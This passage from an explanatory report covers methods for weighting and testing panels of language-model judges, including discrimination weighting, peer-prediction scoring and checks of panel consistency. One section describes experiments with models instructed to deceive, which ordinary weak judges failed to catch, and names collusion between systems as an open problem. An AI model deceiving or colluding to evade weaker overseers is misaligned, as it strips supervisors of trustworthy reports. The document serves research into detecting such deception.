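where sᵢ and sⱼ are the systems' strengths and γₖ is the judge's discrimination, meaning how strongly it responds to a difference in strength. If two systems differ by 1, a judge with a discrimination of 3 prefers the stronger one 95% of the time. A judge with a discrimination of 0.05 does so 51% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin.

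A program searches for the system strengths and judge discriminations that make the observed verdicts most likely. The more consistently a judge's verdicts fit the emerging ranking, the higher its discrimination and the more influence it has over the ranking.

The researchers tried this on a pool of six judges they considered weak and two they considered strong. The strong judges, kimi-k2-thinking-turbo and moonshot-v1-128k, received the highest values, 3.5 and 2.9. Qwen3-235B, from the weak group, was close behind at 2.8. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B received 0.05, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that it almost always chose the first response.

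Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference came from fitting the same weighted model to a larger set of verdicts, which favours the weighted method. Human votes from Chatbot Arena are a more independent reference, and weighting raised the correlation with them from 0.970 to 0.996 in a test with ten judges and 20 older systems. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.21 on each score.

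The method can reduce the influence of judges that choose almost at random, but it doesn't protect against a bias that most of the panel shares. Suppose five judges consistently prefer longer answers and a sixth prefers correct ones. The ranking that best fits their verdicts will largely order answers by length, so the five will get high discrimination. The method will treat the sixth judge's verdicts as noise, and that judge will lose most of its influence even though it prefers correct answers. The researchers state that discrimination is relative to the ranking the model has learned and doesn't measure correctness. They also assume that judges' errors are independent once strength and discrimination are taken into account, and leave shared biases to future work.

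### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Peer prediction doesn't ask a judge for a preference at all. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a weak model predict what other systems answered. The weak model, which they call an expert, assigns a probability to another system's answer twice, once from the question alone and once after reading the answer that is to be scored. The score is

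log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer),

added up over all the other systems and all the experts. If reading an answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the answer earns log 4, or 1.39. If it misleads the expert and the probability falls to 5%, the answer loses 0.69.

The method relies on informed answers being more useful for prediction. A system that has solved a tricky problem may also reveal where others are likely to make mistakes, while a vague or false answer helps the expert little. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the systems and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. No system can then gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately for large, varied groups.

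In one experiment, the expert was Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the systems were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion. Over about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects, the larger models received higher average scores. A weak model's predictions were therefore enough to rank much larger systems, though nobody asked Mistral-7B which system was more capable. The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only three systems from one family and used size as a stand-in for the quality of reasoning.

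Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish copies of a model instructed to answer honestly from copies instructed to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, even when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. But all the copies had the same capability, so this result doesn't show whether a wide gap makes it easier to rank systems by capability.

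Larger panels of expert models detected deception better when the smaller models had more weight. With weights inversely proportional to size, a model with 135 million parameters counts about 52 times as much as one with 7 billion. This suggests that the largest model on a panel should not always have the most influence.

Shared errors are a problem here too. The theorems cover a system that deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion between systems as an open problem. Even without collusion, if most systems make the same mistake, an answer that contains it could help the expert predict the other answers better than a correct answer would.

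### How to test a panel

Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time all agree on 37% of pairs, and are right on 93% of those. If three judges with the same accuracy always make the same errors, they agree on every pair but are right on only 70%. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would probably trust the second panel more. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two judges pick different sources as more capable, one of them must be wrong.

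Judges may also agree because they all respond to the same trait, which need not be capability. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models described alien creatures. Three judges from different companies labelled ten features of each creature, such as how it moves, as typical of animals on Earth or as a departure. Their agreement on the total score was 0.913 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 with the ranking from the other two. Four of the models had a judge from their own family on the panel, and removing that judge did not change their ranks.

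The panel passes every test of consistency, but its ranking does not resemble a ranking by capability. Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model, came first, and OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra came ninth. The benchmark measures how unusual the creatures are and tends to give longer descriptions higher scores, so this ranking isn't a fault in it. But a panel asked about capability could be just as consistent while responding mainly to inventiveness or length.

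People can also agree on the wrong trait. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 of the customer-service conversations for satisfaction. The raters agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, and ratings by two language models correlated with theirs at 0.83 and 0.85. Yet 23 of the 40 conversations the people rated as satisfying (57.5%) had failed to do what the customer needed. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a high rating was no evidence of success. Checking a panel of models against human ratings would not have revealed this problem.

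A proper check compares the panel's rankings with the sources' capability as measured on other questions. It should report results for pairs close in capability separately, since pairs far apart can produce a high correlation on their own. For oversight, it also needs sources stronger than every judge and sources of a newer kind than those used to set the panel's weights, such as the reasoning models that one judge in the saturation study badly underrated. Some pairs should include an obvious cue that favors the weaker source, such as a longer answer.

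The same data would show whether the extra judges are worth having. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9%. If they are both wrong on the same 25% of pairs, the second judge adds little. With 100 independent pairs, chance would rarely move the 9% figure by more than six points, so an experimenter could easily tell these cases apart. The panel also has to beat its best single member. The experimenter should choose that member on a separate set of pairs, because the judge that happens to do best on the test pairs will look better than it is.
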